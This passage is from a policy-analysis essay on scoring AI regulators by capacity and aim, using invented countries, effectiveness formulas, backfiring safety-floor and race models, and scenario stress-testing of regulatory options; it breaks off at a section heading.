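E = (49 − 41) / (62 − 41) = 8 / 21 ≈ 0.38

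Helm and Sprinz report 0.39, presumably from unrounded figures. Most of the fall in emissions would have happened without the agreement, which achieved a little under two-fifths of what was left to gain.

To get the no-regime figure, Helm and Sprinz averaged the results of expert interviews with the estimates of one long-standing specialist. Research teams in ten countries had interviewed senior experts from government, environmental groups and universities. Helm and Sprinz calculated the optimum from an economic model. Without an agreement, each country in the model cuts emissions until the cost of removing one more tonne equals the damage that tonne would do at home. In the optimum, each country also counts the damage its pollution does abroad, so countries generally cut more.

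Helm and Sprinz did not use the treaty's own target as the optimum, because a treaty with an easy target would then look effective. The sulphur protocol's target, for example, was a 30 per cent cut in emissions, but the experts thought emissions would have fallen by 41 per cent without it. A scenario builder should be equally wary of judging a regulator only by the goals it sets itself.

Changing the objective changes E even if nothing else changes. Helm and Sprinz's optimum balances the cost of cleaner air against the damage from pollution. Suppose someone instead wants to end all damage to lakes and forests, which would take a cut of 80 per cent (an invented figure). E for the same agreement and emissions is then 8 / 39, or about 0.21.

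In the later debate over *Measuring the Effectiveness*, Young called the optimum "essentially contested", meaning that people will always disagree about what it should be. Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal accepted this in *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness* (2003) and replied that the formula's basic logic also works with other standards, such as equity or economic efficiency. Young also warned that an agreement could score well and still do more harm than good, because the formula leaves out side effects.

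E is also sensitive to errors when there was little to gain. For sulphur in Switzerland, the estimates were 55 per cent without the agreement and 56 per cent at the optimum, so an error of one percentage point would move the country's score by 0.92, almost the whole scale.

For AI scenarios, E is best used alongside the marks for capacity and aim, because a low E does not show whether a regulator was weak or focused on other risks. In the simple model used earlier for Belmar and Corran, E equals capacity multiplied by the share of effort spent on that risk, provided that nothing would reduce the risk without a regulator and a perfect regulator would remove it all. Belmar's score of 0.09 after its outbreak could equally belong to a weak regulator that worked only on pathogens.

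### Whether "misaimed" only means "not my priorities"

A sceptic could say that these scores present a preference as a measurement, and that a scorer who calls a regulator misaimed only means that it should have had other priorities. The sceptic could find good evidence for this in current arguments over AI policy.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through society gradually, as electricity and the internet did. They worry most about people and companies using it for their own ends and causing harms such as inequality and concentrated power. They call the risk of catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues harmful goals of its own, speculative. They mean that further research might show the risk to be zero. They want governments to focus on resilience, the ability to limit harm when something goes wrong.

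They reject nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for instance by requiring licences or banning open-weight models (models anyone can download). They think the knowledge needed to build AI is already too widespread for this to work. They also think restricting access would leave many users dependent on a few models, so that a flaw in one could affect them all.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 paper by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, starts from a different objective, which its title states. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that nonproliferation looks appealing, and possibly necessary, to anyone who expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), since governments could monitor a handful of developers more easily than thousands. They also accept that releasing models openly, which they favour, could make a superintelligence harder to control.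 They doubt a compromise would work, because a defence against one danger can worsen the other.

Suppose a capable government licenses every powerful model and bans open weights. Someone whose main goal is to prevent extinction could call this policy well aimed. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably call it misaimed, because it strengthens the largest companies and draws attention away from other defences.

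But only part of this dispute is about priorities. Both sides want to prevent an engineered outbreak, for example. In a later essay for the Knight Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan propose better screening of orders for synthetic biological material and closer tracking of dangerous substances. An attacker needs materials with or without help from AI. Whether such checks would stop more attacks than licensing AI models is a factual question, so evidence can show that one side is wrong about the best target even when both agree on the objective.

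The sides in this dispute also agree on much about capacity. Narayanan and Kapoor list measures they expect to help however AI turns out, including early-warning systems, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government.

Capacity can influence aim, however. The later essay argues that resilience needs new laws, funding and cooperation among many agencies, and that the American federal government is not known for being good at this. Restricting a few AI companies is more tempting because the president can do it alone. A scorer who finds a government focusing on AI developers should check whether officials chose them because they think the danger lies there or because developers are easier to restrict.

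To meet much of the sceptic's objection, scorers should name the objective beside every mark and score each hazard separately. Naming the objective keeps readers from taking "misaimed for preventing mass-casualty misuse" to mean "misaimed" in general. Separate scores are better than a combined one because a combined score needs weights, which reintroduce the scorer's priorities where readers may not notice them. Leaving out the weights does not solve this, because the mix of scenarios in the collection then acts as a hidden weighting, as Mengesha and colleagues say of their own unweighted ratings.

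Scorers should publish their disagreements. Marks of 0, 0, 3 and 3 have the same average as marks of 1, 1, 2 and 2, but the scorers in the first group seriously disagree. Hovi and colleagues suggest looking at the distribution of expert estimates instead of a single figure. Mengesha and colleagues have raters state their reasons before their scores, which helps a reader see whether the raters disagree about what a regulator does or about whether it works. If scorers disagree about the objective itself, their scores need separate columns.

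### One regulator under two objectives

Five imaginary scorers assess Belmar's regulator as it was before the outbreak. They use two objectives and mark each component from 0 to 3. For aim, 3 means the component suits the objective well.

| | Protect elections from faked images | Prevent mass-casualty misuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Capacity** | | |
| Legal authority | 3 | 3 |
| Expertise | 3 | 2 |
| Access to information | 3 | 3 |
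| Enforcement | 3 | 3 |
| Reach across borders | 2 | 2 |
| **Aim** | | |
| Hazard | 3 | 0 |
| Regulated actor | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Measured proxy | 3 | 0 |
| Beneficiary | 2 | 0 |

The capacity marks are almost the same in both columns. Expertise drops to 2 for mass-casualty misuse because the regulator employs few biologists, although it could borrow some from the health ministry within months. The marks for hazard and proxy fall from 3 to 0 because inspectors spend their time on images and copyright and judge their success by how quickly fakes disappear. The beneficiary mark is only 2 even for elections, because national politicians get faster help than local candidates.

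The scorers then estimate E. For elections, they use the percentage of faked images that websites remove within a day. They put this at 20 without the regulator, 65 with it and 80 at best, since some fakes are hard to tell from satire:

E = (65 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 0.75

For mass-casualty misuse, they use the percentage of dangerous models that never reach the market. Developers' own tests would stop 30 per cent, and a perfect regulator would raise that to 90. Belmar's inspectors do not look for pathogen risks, so the actual figure is still 30:

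E = (30 − 30) / (90 − 30) = 0

The scorers disagree only about which actor to regulate to prevent mass-casualty misuse. Three give a 3, because Belmar already licenses the developers whose models could help an attacker. The other two give a 1, because they would rather stop attackers at the companies that make DNA to order, which Belmar does not regulate. All five have the same objective, so they could test their disagreement by having trusted experts try to get dangerous help from the models and dangerous DNA from the companies. They would then compare how often each succeeds.

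## When strong rules with the wrong target make things worse

Most developers do some safety work voluntarily, and a rule can lead them to drop it or move the staff elsewhere. If they drop more than the rule adds, the country ends up less safe than it would have been with no rule. The product formula used earlier for Belmar and Corran can't show this harm because it never gives a result below zero. It treats a regulator that ignores the decisive hazard as useless at worst, which is true only if developers behave as they would have without the regulator. A stronger regulator could repair the damage or add to it, depending on which part of its aim is wrong.

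### A safety floor on the wrong firm

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use a five-step game to model a product that passes through two companies. A developer builds a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening.

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety, called a floor, for the developer, the specialist or both.
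2. The two companies bargain over how to split the revenue.
3. The developer invests in safety or gives up the project.
4. The specialist sees the result and either adds more safety or gives up.
5. The product earns revenue, and the companies split it as agreed.

In the simplest version, the companies can invest only in safety. Revenue rises in proportion to the final level of safety, and each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds. Doubling a contribution quadruples its cost, so it is cheaper for the two companies to share the work than for one to do it all.

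The numbers that follow are a worked example of the model, not figures from the paper. Suppose each unit of final safety earns revenue of 2, the companies split it equally, and both cost coefficients are 0.5. If the developer brings safety to d and the specialist takes it on to f, then:

developer's profit = f − 0.5d²

specialist's profit = f − 0.5(f − d)²

Without regulation, the specialist gains 1 from each extra unit of safety, so it stops after adding one unit, when the next would cost more than 1. The developer can predict this, faces the same trade-off, and also adds one unit. Final safety is therefore 2.0, and each company earns 2 − 0.5 = 1.5.

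Now the regulator sets a safety floor of 1.8 for the specialist alone, below the 2.0 the companies already reach. The developer can now invest nothing, because the specialist must then supply all 1.8 units to sell the product legally. That costs the specialist 0.5 × 1.8² = 1.62 and leaves it a profit of 0.18, so it stays in business. The developer earns 1.8 by investing nothing, compared with 1.5 by investing as before, so it stops investing and final safety falls from 2.0 to 1.8.

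The developer could not have done this without the floor, because the specialist would then have added only its usual one unit and the developer would have earned 1.

| Rule | Developer's level | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Floor of 1.8 on the specialist | 0 | 1.8 | 1.80 | 0.18 |
| Floor of 2.5 on the specialist | 0.26 | 2.5 | 2.47 | 0 |
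| Floor of 1.8 on the developer | 1.8 | 2.8 | 1.18 | 2.30 |
| Floors of 1.5 on the developer and 3.0 on the specialist | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.88 | 1.88 |

The same floor of 1.8 works well if the regulator applies it to the developer. The developer has to supply 1.8 units, the specialist still finds it worthwhile to add one more, and final safety rises to 2.8.

In this example, only safety floors between 1.5 and 2.0 on the specialist make the product less safe than it would be without regulation. Below 1.5, the developer earns more by investing as before. At 2.0 or above, the law requires at least the old level of safety, so the result cannot be worse. With a floor of 2.5, the developer invests just enough to stop the specialist from giving up. The specialist makes no profit, but final safety rises to 2.5.

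Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies get a share of the revenue, some weak floor on the specialist will backfire. The range of harmful floors widens as the developer's share grows. They also used a computer to solve 49,686 games in which companies invest in performance as well as safety. Floors again backfired when they were just below the unregulated level and fell mainly on the specialist. In one example with three specialists, a floor on the specialists alone made products less safe in two of the three domains.

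They also prove that suitable floors on both companies can raise safety and both companies' profits, as in the last row of the table. Each company would willingly do more if it were sure the other would too, but without a rule the specialist does best by cutting back once the developer has invested. Regulation binds both companies, which may be one reason some companies ask for it.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a similar supply chain and gives a reason a developer might keep investing in safety without a rule. Firms that use an AI model bear costs when it makes mistakes, so they will pay more for a safer one. That analysis covers lower-impact errors, where a customer is likely to notice the difference. A customer who never sees an attempted biological attack has less reason to pay extra for protection against one.

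In Laufer and colleagues' game, regulation backfires because of a fault in one component of aim, the choice of which actor to regulate. Belmar's regulator instead targeted the wrong hazard. The game cannot represent that fault because it combines all harms, from physical injury to political damage, into one safety score, so any investment in safety counts towards the right hazard. In the game, a strong enough floor can make up for regulating the wrong company, but we can't infer from this whether a strong rule can make up for targeting the wrong hazard.

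### A rule that covers the wrong hazard

Suppose a developer in Belmar has ten safety staff and chooses to assign six to biological weapons risks and four to faked images. Belmar then passes a law requiring image checks that take nine people. If the developer keeps its staff at ten, it has one person left for biological weapons risks.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) provides the economic theory behind this example. Holmstrom and Milgrom study an employer who can measure only some of a worker's tasks. One of their cases is a proposal to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina was caught giving her geography classes the answers to a state test to improve her rating.

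In their main model, the worker's cost depends only on total effort, so a reward for one task draws effort away from the others. Without a bonus, the worker will still do some work, up to a limit, and will divide it as the employer asks. If the employer offers a bonus for the measured task alone, the worker puts all effort into that task.

Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can easily measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not whether the builder pays attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that attention, the best contract sets a fixed price with no bonus for finishing on time.

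They also derive a formula for cases in which the worker continues to do some of both tasks. If the employer can measure one task perfectly and the other not at all, the best reward for a little more effort on the measured task is:

reward = value of the measured task − k × value of the unmeasured task

Here, k is the effort taken from the unmeasured task for each unit added to the measured one. If the result is negative, the employer would do better to discourage the measured task, even though it is useful in itself.

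For the developer in Belmar, k depends on how the company finds the extra five people for image checks.

| How the developer responds | Staff on faked images | Staff on biological weapons | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 4 | 6 | – |
| Keeps ten staff | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Expands to twelve | 9 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Expands to fifteen | 9 | 6 | 0 |

With ten staff, the law does harm if a person working on biological weapons prevents more damage than a person working on faked images. If the law leads the developer to expand its team to fifteen, nobody has to leave the biological weapons work, so the image checks are a pure gain. The rule could even help with the neglected hazard. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that rewarding one task is more attractive when doing that task makes the other easier, which would make k negative. Image checks might do this if they led the developer to build testing software that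 its pathogen team could also use.

The earlier effectiveness score of 0 for Belmar's regulator assumed that developers' own pathogen tests would go on stopping 30 per cent of dangerous models, against 90 per cent under a perfect regulator. But suppose every developer cut its pathogen team from six people to one, and the tests became less effective in proportion. They would then stop only 5 per cent, and the score would be:

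E = (5 − 30) / (90 − 30) ≈ −0.42

A weaker regulator would have done less damage. If developers expected lax enforcement and moved only half as many people, they would still have 3.5 staff on biological weapons. When a rule targets the wrong hazard and the number of staff is fixed, stronger enforcement makes the outcome worse. In Laufer and colleagues' game, by contrast, raising the floor eventually improves the outcome. Belmar could still use its strength to reduce the harm by requiring developers to hire the extra five people.

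It could also require a separate pathogen team that managers may not reassign. Similarly, in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer with two workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the rest, so that strong incentives for the first do not pull the second away from work that nobody can measure.

The analogy between an employee and a regulated company has limits. An employer in the model knows what both tasks are worth and sets the reward accordingly, whereas a legislature may not know that the neglected task exists. The harm also requires that the company was already doing useful work on the neglected hazard, since a rule can't draw staff away from biological weapons risks if none were working on them.

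### 1a3orn's argument and the replies

1a3orn (2023), a pseudonymous writer on AI, argues through short stories in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* that AI rules will often divert safety work in this way. In the first story, Alice works on an AI company's safety team and worries that a new model has undiscovered dangerous abilities. The regulator will not approve the model until it gets better at recognising certain faces, such as those with tattoos or heavy piercings. Alice and her manager both consider this a minor fault. The rules predate an important technical advance, and everyone knows they are obsolete. Alice's manager tells her to work only on getting the approval or lose her job.

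The story fits the multitask model with a fixed number of staff. 1a3orn expects this kind of misdirection to be almost universal, since there are nearly as many theories of AI safety as theorists, and cites the ethics boards that review research on human subjects as a precedent. But the story is less conclusive than it seems, because the rule reduces safety only if there were dangerous abilities to find and more searching would have found them. Alice has already spent two months looking, and a colleague has spent one, without finding any.

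Other stories in the post concern who benefits. In one, a regulator approves large computing requests from big AI companies and defence contractors but refuses a small group that wants to run a harmless experiment on how models work internally. In another, a licence requirement for large models shuts down open-source competitors and leaves a few companies with enormous power. In a third, the United States bans most AI research, which then moves to countries that care less about safety. 1a3orn presents the stories as illustrations of patterns rather than predictions, and some deliberately contradict one another. 1a3orn claims that more than one of these patterns would probably appear if heavy regulation passed.

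Companies can also escape a rule without moving any staff. *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* predicts that developers will pass off a more dangerous model as a slight improvement on an old one to avoid recertification, and compares this to Boeing's 737 MAX. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) treats such behaviour as a normal response to competition. Because duties grow with assessed risk, firms have reason to reduce their formal exposure instead of the harm, or to pass the risk to the companies and people who use their products. A regulator would then see compliance improve while the harm reappeared elsewhere.

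One reader of 1a3orn's post replied that aircraft manufacturing suffers from several of these faults, yet flying is probably safer with substantial regulation than without it. 1a3orn answered that people disagree far more about what makes AI safe than about what makes aircraft safe. Rules written during such a disagreement may fix in law the views of whoever happened to win a political struggle, or views that everybody rejects two years later. Crashes also give aviation regulators feedback that a regulator guarding against a rare catastrophe lacks. Still, the aviation example shows that the harm from misdirected rules does not have to outweigh the benefit of good ones.

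The dispute resumed in the comments on a later post, *AI regulation is unsafe*. One commenter summarised the case for regulation by saying that rules often misfire, but a world that does not regulate AGI is in even greater danger. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that he had seen supporters of such rules write little about how regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator, could increase the risk. The commenter was comparing averages, and could be right even if some rules do serious harm.

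*How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* also favours regulation. Its author wants a global ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe, and thinks weaker rules are modestly good in the meantime. Weaker rules could expose dangerous behaviour, for example by protecting whistleblowers, or give regulators the monitoring systems that a ban would need. The drawbacks listed include regulation fatigue, where politicians feel they have already dealt with the problem, and the risk that companies will train models to pass required tests. The author found no clear evidence on whether weak rules make stronger ones more or less likely.

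The author also considers the objection that rules might keep companies from taking more sensible precautions on their own, but finds it hard to believe given the companies' records. This challenges the most important assumption in 1a3orn's argument, that a company without the rule would have let Alice continue. A badly aimed rule can do great harm if most companies have the equivalent of six people on the decisive hazard, but it can only waste effort if they have none. 1a3orn does not estimate which is closer to the truth. A researcher could find out by comparing how safety teams divide their time before and after a new law.

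### Safety rules in a race

Competition gives companies another reason to skimp on safety, and researchers use race models to study when a rule can prevent this. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models teams that compete for a large prize by developing AI. In each round, a team can act safely, which costs money, or unsafely, which costs nothing and makes it s times as fast. An unsafe team may lose everything it has gained in a setback, with probability p if it acts unsafely in every round. Teams tend to copy whichever strategy has earned the most.

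When the race is short, the prize matters more than anything earned along the way. Two safe teams share the prize. Two unsafe teams share it s times as quickly, but each keeps its half with a probability of only 1 − p. Safety is therefore better for both if 1 > s(1 − p), which is the same as:

p > 1 − 1/s

But a team can also win the whole prize by being unsafe against a safe rival. Suppose half of a team's rivals are safe and half are unsafe. A safe team gets half a prize from a race against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe team gets a whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, multiplied by s(1 − p). Safety is then the more successful strategy, and the one that spreads, only if 0.5 > 1.5s(1 − p), or:

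p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. They divide races into three zones.

| Risk of a setback | Best for the teams together | What teams do without a rule | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.78 | Safe | Safe | None |
| 0.33 to 0.78 | Safe | Unsafe | Helps |
| Below 0.33 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Harms |

As more teams join a short race, at least one is more likely to cut corners and win, so the middle zone expands until the top zone disappears. In a long race, the income from each round matters more than the distant prize, and teams may be more cautious than is good for them. Han and colleagues find that less monitoring can raise welfare in that case.

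In the table, "harms" means that the competing teams earn less, not that AI becomes more dangerous, because the model measures welfare by the teams' average payoff. In an extension, Han and colleagues let setbacks affect rival teams too and found the same three zones in short races. But a scenario builder who wants to prevent mass casualties also has to count harm to people outside the race.

At a risk of 0.2, unsafe racing is worth 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 times as much to the teams as safe racing. Suppose we add to the model a public harm from each setback, equal to two-thirds of the value of the prize. The advantage then disappears, since 1.5 × (0.8 − 0.2 × 0.67) is about 1. If the public loss is any greater, a safety rule that the original model counts as harmful becomes beneficial. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives some support to the focus on private losses,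 arguing that many of the worst risks of advanced AI may fall first on developers and their immediate users, but an engineered pathogen would spread beyond them.

A regulator also has to know which zone a race is in. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, consider that unrealistic early on, when nobody has good data on the risk or on how much speed teams gain by taking risks. They propose letting teams choose whether to make each other a binding promise to develop safely. If a team breaks its promise, its rival or an outside body punishes it by slowing it down. A team that makes no promise can take risks freely. In their simulations of short races, this produced more safety in the middle zone than punishment alone, without suppressing useful risk-taking in the low-risk zone. But a team that endangers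 the public can also decline to promise, so the scheme suits risks that the teams themselves bear.

An experiment with human players casts doubt on how well such thresholds predict behaviour. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Each unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps instead of 1 but added to the chance of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. At that speed, a 60 per cent risk would fall in the middle zone under the short-race thresholds, and a 90 per cent risk in the safe zone. Yet the 60 and 90 per cent groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the unsafe option. The experiment had its own payoffs and an uncertain length, so it did not exactly test the earlier model.

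Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so and when they were falling behind. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these analyses in advance, so the findings are less certain than the result on risk levels. They conclude that policy should reduce competitive pressure and encourage cooperation instead of concentrating on each developer's own risk. If they are right, raising penalties could have little effect on a company that is mainly afraid of its rival, even if the regulator has chosen the right hazard.

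Firms might also slow down together without a rule. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses when two profit-seeking firms would do this voluntarily. In its model, each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from a complete pause to a full race. If the firms' capabilities are level and not too far beyond what safety research can handle, both can find it worthwhile to pause. Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patient firms all make this easier to sustain.

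Even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI can, both firms can still end up racing. A government could help by funding research on the decisive hazard or by assuring each firm that the other has slowed down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites related work in which hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. Inspectors could therefore make a pause more stable by measuring those capabilities, but checking only for faked images would not reassure either firm that the other had slowed down.

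Competition policy can also affect safety when safety isn't its aim. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reports a 2026 result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting the industry among more developers shifts its resources towards speed. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, by contrast, more competition among the firms that use a developer's model generally leads to more investment in safety. Breaking up the largest developers to lower prices might therefore speed up the race, while opening the market for products built on their models might make those models more reliable.

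## The two-by-two of capacity and aim

A scenario team can separate capacity from aim by giving each its own axis. The reference objective here is to prevent mass-casualty misuse of AI. AI progress is the same in every cell. Each cell describes the regulator that a new government inherits, so changes to the regulator remain policies for that government to test.

Arden, Belmar and Corran fill three of the cells. Dellin fills the fourth, with Corran's small staff and Belmar's priorities. The product formula used earlier gives the share of the risk each regulator removes. Capacity is 0.9 or 0.3, and the share of effort on biological weapons is 0.8 or 0.1. Belmar is shown as it was after its outbreak, when it moved a tenth of its inspectors.

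| | Misaimed | Well aimed |
|---|---|---|
| **High capacity** | Belmar: 0.09 | Arden: 0.72 |
| **Low capacity** | Dellin: 0.03 | Corran: 0.24 |

### Four futures

In Arden, inspectors spend most of their time trying to get dangerous biological help out of models that developers want to sell. Developers' licences depend on the result, so they keep biologists on staff and test early. An observer sees delayed launches, a few licence refusals with published reasons, and complaints about the cost. Faked images of politicians are common because few inspectors work on them. Arden succeeds when a developer withdraws a dangerous model before anyone outside the company has used it, which seldom makes the news. It can still fail because more than a quarter of the risk remains, including from models that attackers download from abroad.

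Belmar's inspectors are just as busy and its developers just as obedient, but the developers have hired image specialists and cut the teams that looked for pathogen risks. To an observer, the regulator looks admirable because it answers complaints within a day and wins its court cases. It hardly ever refuses a licence on biological grounds, which is a warning sign, but few people think to check. Belmar fails suddenly, when a group uses a licensed model to start an outbreak.

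In 2019, many people at home and abroad considered Britain, like Belmar, one of the countries best prepared for a pandemic. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Report* concluded that it had prepared for the wrong kind of pandemic. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, and nobody had properly tested it. Britain also had no system for testing, tracing and isolating people that it could expand quickly, and its health services were already close to their limits. Its capacity was lower than its reputation suggested, which puts it somewhere between Belmar and Dellin.

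The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is a clearer case of an able regulator with questionable priorities. According to *Reducing Risk* (1990), a report by the agency's science advisers, two decades of environmental policy had brought real benefits, but the resources the agency gave each problem correlated little with the risk it posed. Congress had passed a law for each problem as it became visible. Each EPA office carried out its own laws, and hardly anyone compared one problem with another.

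Corran's inspectors look for biological dangers, but they cannot make every developer cooperate. The larger domestic firms let them in, while smaller ones delay inspections and foreign ones do not reply. An observer sees half-finished evaluations and public warnings about models that stay on sale. Corran succeeds when a dangerous model happens to come from a firm it can inspect.

Dellin's regulator publishes guidance on labelling faked images and occasionally fines a company. Developers mostly ignore the regulator and do the same pathogen testing they would have done without it. An observer sees a website, a few press releases and many faked images. When an outbreak comes, the attackers have used a model that nobody in government examined, as they probably would have in Corran.

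### When the two weak futures merge

In the formula, a well-aimed regulator removes more risk than a misaimed one by capacity × (0.8 − 0.1), or 0.7 times capacity. Good aim therefore removes an extra 0.63 of the risk in the two strong countries and an extra 0.21 in the two weak ones. If capacity fell to 0.05, the difference would be only 0.035. A well-aimed regulator would still remove eight times as much risk as a misaimed one, but both would remove so little that the outcome would depend on other things, such as what developers do voluntarily. In that case, one weak scenario is enough, and the team can use the fourth scenario for something else.

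The team may still want both if its stories run long enough for regulators to grow. If Corran and Dellin each tripled their capacity, Corran would become Arden and Dellin would become Belmar.

### Testing four policies

*Policy Stress-testing (Windtunnelling)* (2024) is a British government template for testing policy options against four scenarios. Planners mark each option "robust", "modify" or "will not work" in each scenario. The marks below are illustrative.

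| Policy | Arden | Belmar | Corran | Dellin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More powers and budget | Robust | Will not work | Robust | Modify |
| Independent review of hazards | Modify | Robust | Modify | Modify |
| Expiry dates on rules | Will not work | Modify | Will not work | Modify |
| Defences outside the regulator | Robust | Modify | Robust | Modify |

Averaging each row would be a mistake, because a policy that does well in three countries may still cause a disaster in the fourth. Poudyal (2026) used a similar principle in *Stress-testing university AI governance*, which tested the published policies of five Australian universities against 15 scenarios. Good marks for other qualities could not make up for documents that gave nobody clear authority to decide a case.

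New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet warns in its guidance that people who run such tests are prone to confirmation bias. A minister who already wants a bigger regulator will probably conclude that it works everywhere. Poudyal fixed the scoring rules before looking at any case, a sensible precaution for planners too.

Giving the regulator more powers and budget works well in both countries with good aim. The next table shows how much more risk each regulator removes if its capacity rises by 0.1, or if it moves another tenth of its effort to biological weapons.

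| | Capacity up by 0.1 | Share of effort up by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Arden | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Belmar | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Corran | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Dellin | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Raising the lower number helps more, because the formula multiplies the increase by the other number. Belmar gains nine times as much from moving inspectors as from an equal increase in capacity. The 0.01 it gains from added capacity could even become a loss if stricter image rules led developers to take more people off pathogen testing.

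### An independent review of hazards

The EPA tried such a review before its science advisers wrote their report. In 1986 and 1987, about 75 of its senior managers and staff compared 31 environmental problems. They found that the problems they judged most serious were often not the ones that Congress and the agency were tackling most aggressively. Congress and the agency had followed public opinion about which risks were greatest.

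Konisky (2001) reports in *Over a Decade of Comparative Risk Analysis* that the review did not immediately shift any resources. The laws the EPA enforced largely determined its budget, so in 1990 the advisers could only urge it to use whatever discretion it had. The "robust" mark for Belmar assumes that its regulator can act on a review's findings. If the law limits inspectors to images and copyright, legislators have to change the law as well.

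Reviewers can also disagree about the order of hazards. By 2001, American agencies, states and towns had completed more than forty rankings like the EPA's, and Konisky found that no two used exactly the same list of problems. The EPA divided outdoor air pollution into three problems, for example, while Vermont treated it as one. A review in Belmar could list faked images as one hazard but divide biological misuse into several, each of which might look minor. The order also depends on who the reviewers are, because experts rank health risks mainly by expected deaths and illness, whereas the public also considers factors such as whether people can control the risk.

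Some procedures exclude a hazard before anyone ranks it. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those estimated to occur less than once in 100,000 years. Mengesha and colleagues point out that these limits rule out the kind of new, uncertain risks that advanced AI poses. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended bringing in outside experts to challenge groupthink and creating an independent statutory body for emergency preparedness. Outside experts would help Belmar only if they could add hazards to the list as well as rank those already on it.

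### Expiry dates on rules

An expiry date forces legislators to decide whether to keep a rule. In Belmar, they could then drop requirements that draw staff away from pathogens, but in Arden and Corran, they might lose a good rule by accident.

The United States lost a rule meant to prevent mass-casualty attacks in this way. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards required certain facilities to report dangerous chemicals, follow security plans and accept inspections. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023), the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme for two years. An attempt to bring up the bill in the Senate failed on 26 July 2023, and the programme expired two days later. CISA, the agency that ran it, could then only encourage facilities to keep up their security.

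Observers told the Congressional Research Service that expertise might fade in both the agency and the industry, so an expiry date can reduce capacity too. Critics doubted the programme's effectiveness and objected to its cost and its overlap with other rules, so they might dispute that it was well aimed. But it lapsed because a vote did not take place, not because Congress examined it and found it useless.

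Renewal does not guarantee a check on aim either. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, reports that 21 of its members evaluate regulations without assessing whether they achieve their objectives. It also finds that governments use expiry dates more to limit the number of rules than to see whether they work. Belmar's legislators could renew their image rules every five years without discussing pathogens.

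The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, a think-tank study of American states, finds that such laws work best when the threat of expiry is credible and renewal is an active choice. This poses a risk for Arden, because its rules might then actually expire. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends a gentler approach, in which governments can readily update the thresholds that decide which developers a rule covers, and an old rule stays in force until somebody replaces it. This protects Arden from accidental expiry, but Belmar would still need someone to notice that its rules were wrong.

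### Defences outside the regulator

A country can also make misuse harder, or limit the damage, without changing its AI regulator. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers and the sequences they request, and hospitals can prepare for an unfamiliar disease. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such measures as an extra layer of protection if technical safeguards fail, but judges current efforts uneven and largely untested.

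These defences still depend partly on the state. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes, for instance, that American policy requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers with robust screening. More generally, *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) observes that governance and public policy shape how well a society can turn its resources into resilience.

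Defences are also aimed at particular risks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists, among other measures, media literacy programmes, which help people cope with AI-generated content but would do nothing about a pathogen. If Belmar's ministers share their regulator's priorities, they may well fund media literacy and neglect DNA screening. Belmar and Dellin therefore get a "modify", meaning that someone with different priorities should choose the defences.

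Preparation for misuse is not a substitute for regulation, because nobody can screen for every route to an attack, and a regulator that blocks a dangerous model removes many routes at once. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which deals with open-weight models, says such preparation should "reinforce, not replace" efforts to govern AI.

### Which choices Belmar reverses

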